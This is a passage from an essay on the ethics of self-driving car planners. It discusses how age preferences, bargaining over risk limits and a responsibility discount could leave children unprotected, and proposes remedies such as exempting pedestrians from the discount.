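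Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare the young, but a car that acted on this preference would have to value lives by age, which the German commission ruled out. The Munich survey did not include children, as its youngest age group was 18 to 20. A panel could invite a teacher or a children's advocate, or hear from older children directly. Advocates could also represent people with dementia or severe learning disabilities, who use the roads too and may be unable to speak for themselves.

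The combination rule also affects how well children are protected. The weight given to a child's interests can shrink when people with more influence bargain for more weight for their own, and children cannot bargain for themselves. A fixed limit on the risk a car may impose on anyone protects children without their taking part, provided the people who set it considered children's injuries as well as the average adult's.

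The responsibility discount could work against a six-year-old who chases a ball into the road. Because she broke the rules, the planner may treat her as responsible for the danger and give her risk less weight. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that software cannot easily judge responsibility, and they deliberately keep age out of the harm calculation, so the planner as described cannot make allowances for a child. Designers could solve this by never applying the discount to people on foot. Some reckless adults would then receive more consideration than they deserve, but that is a minor drawback compared with holding a young child responsible for the danger.
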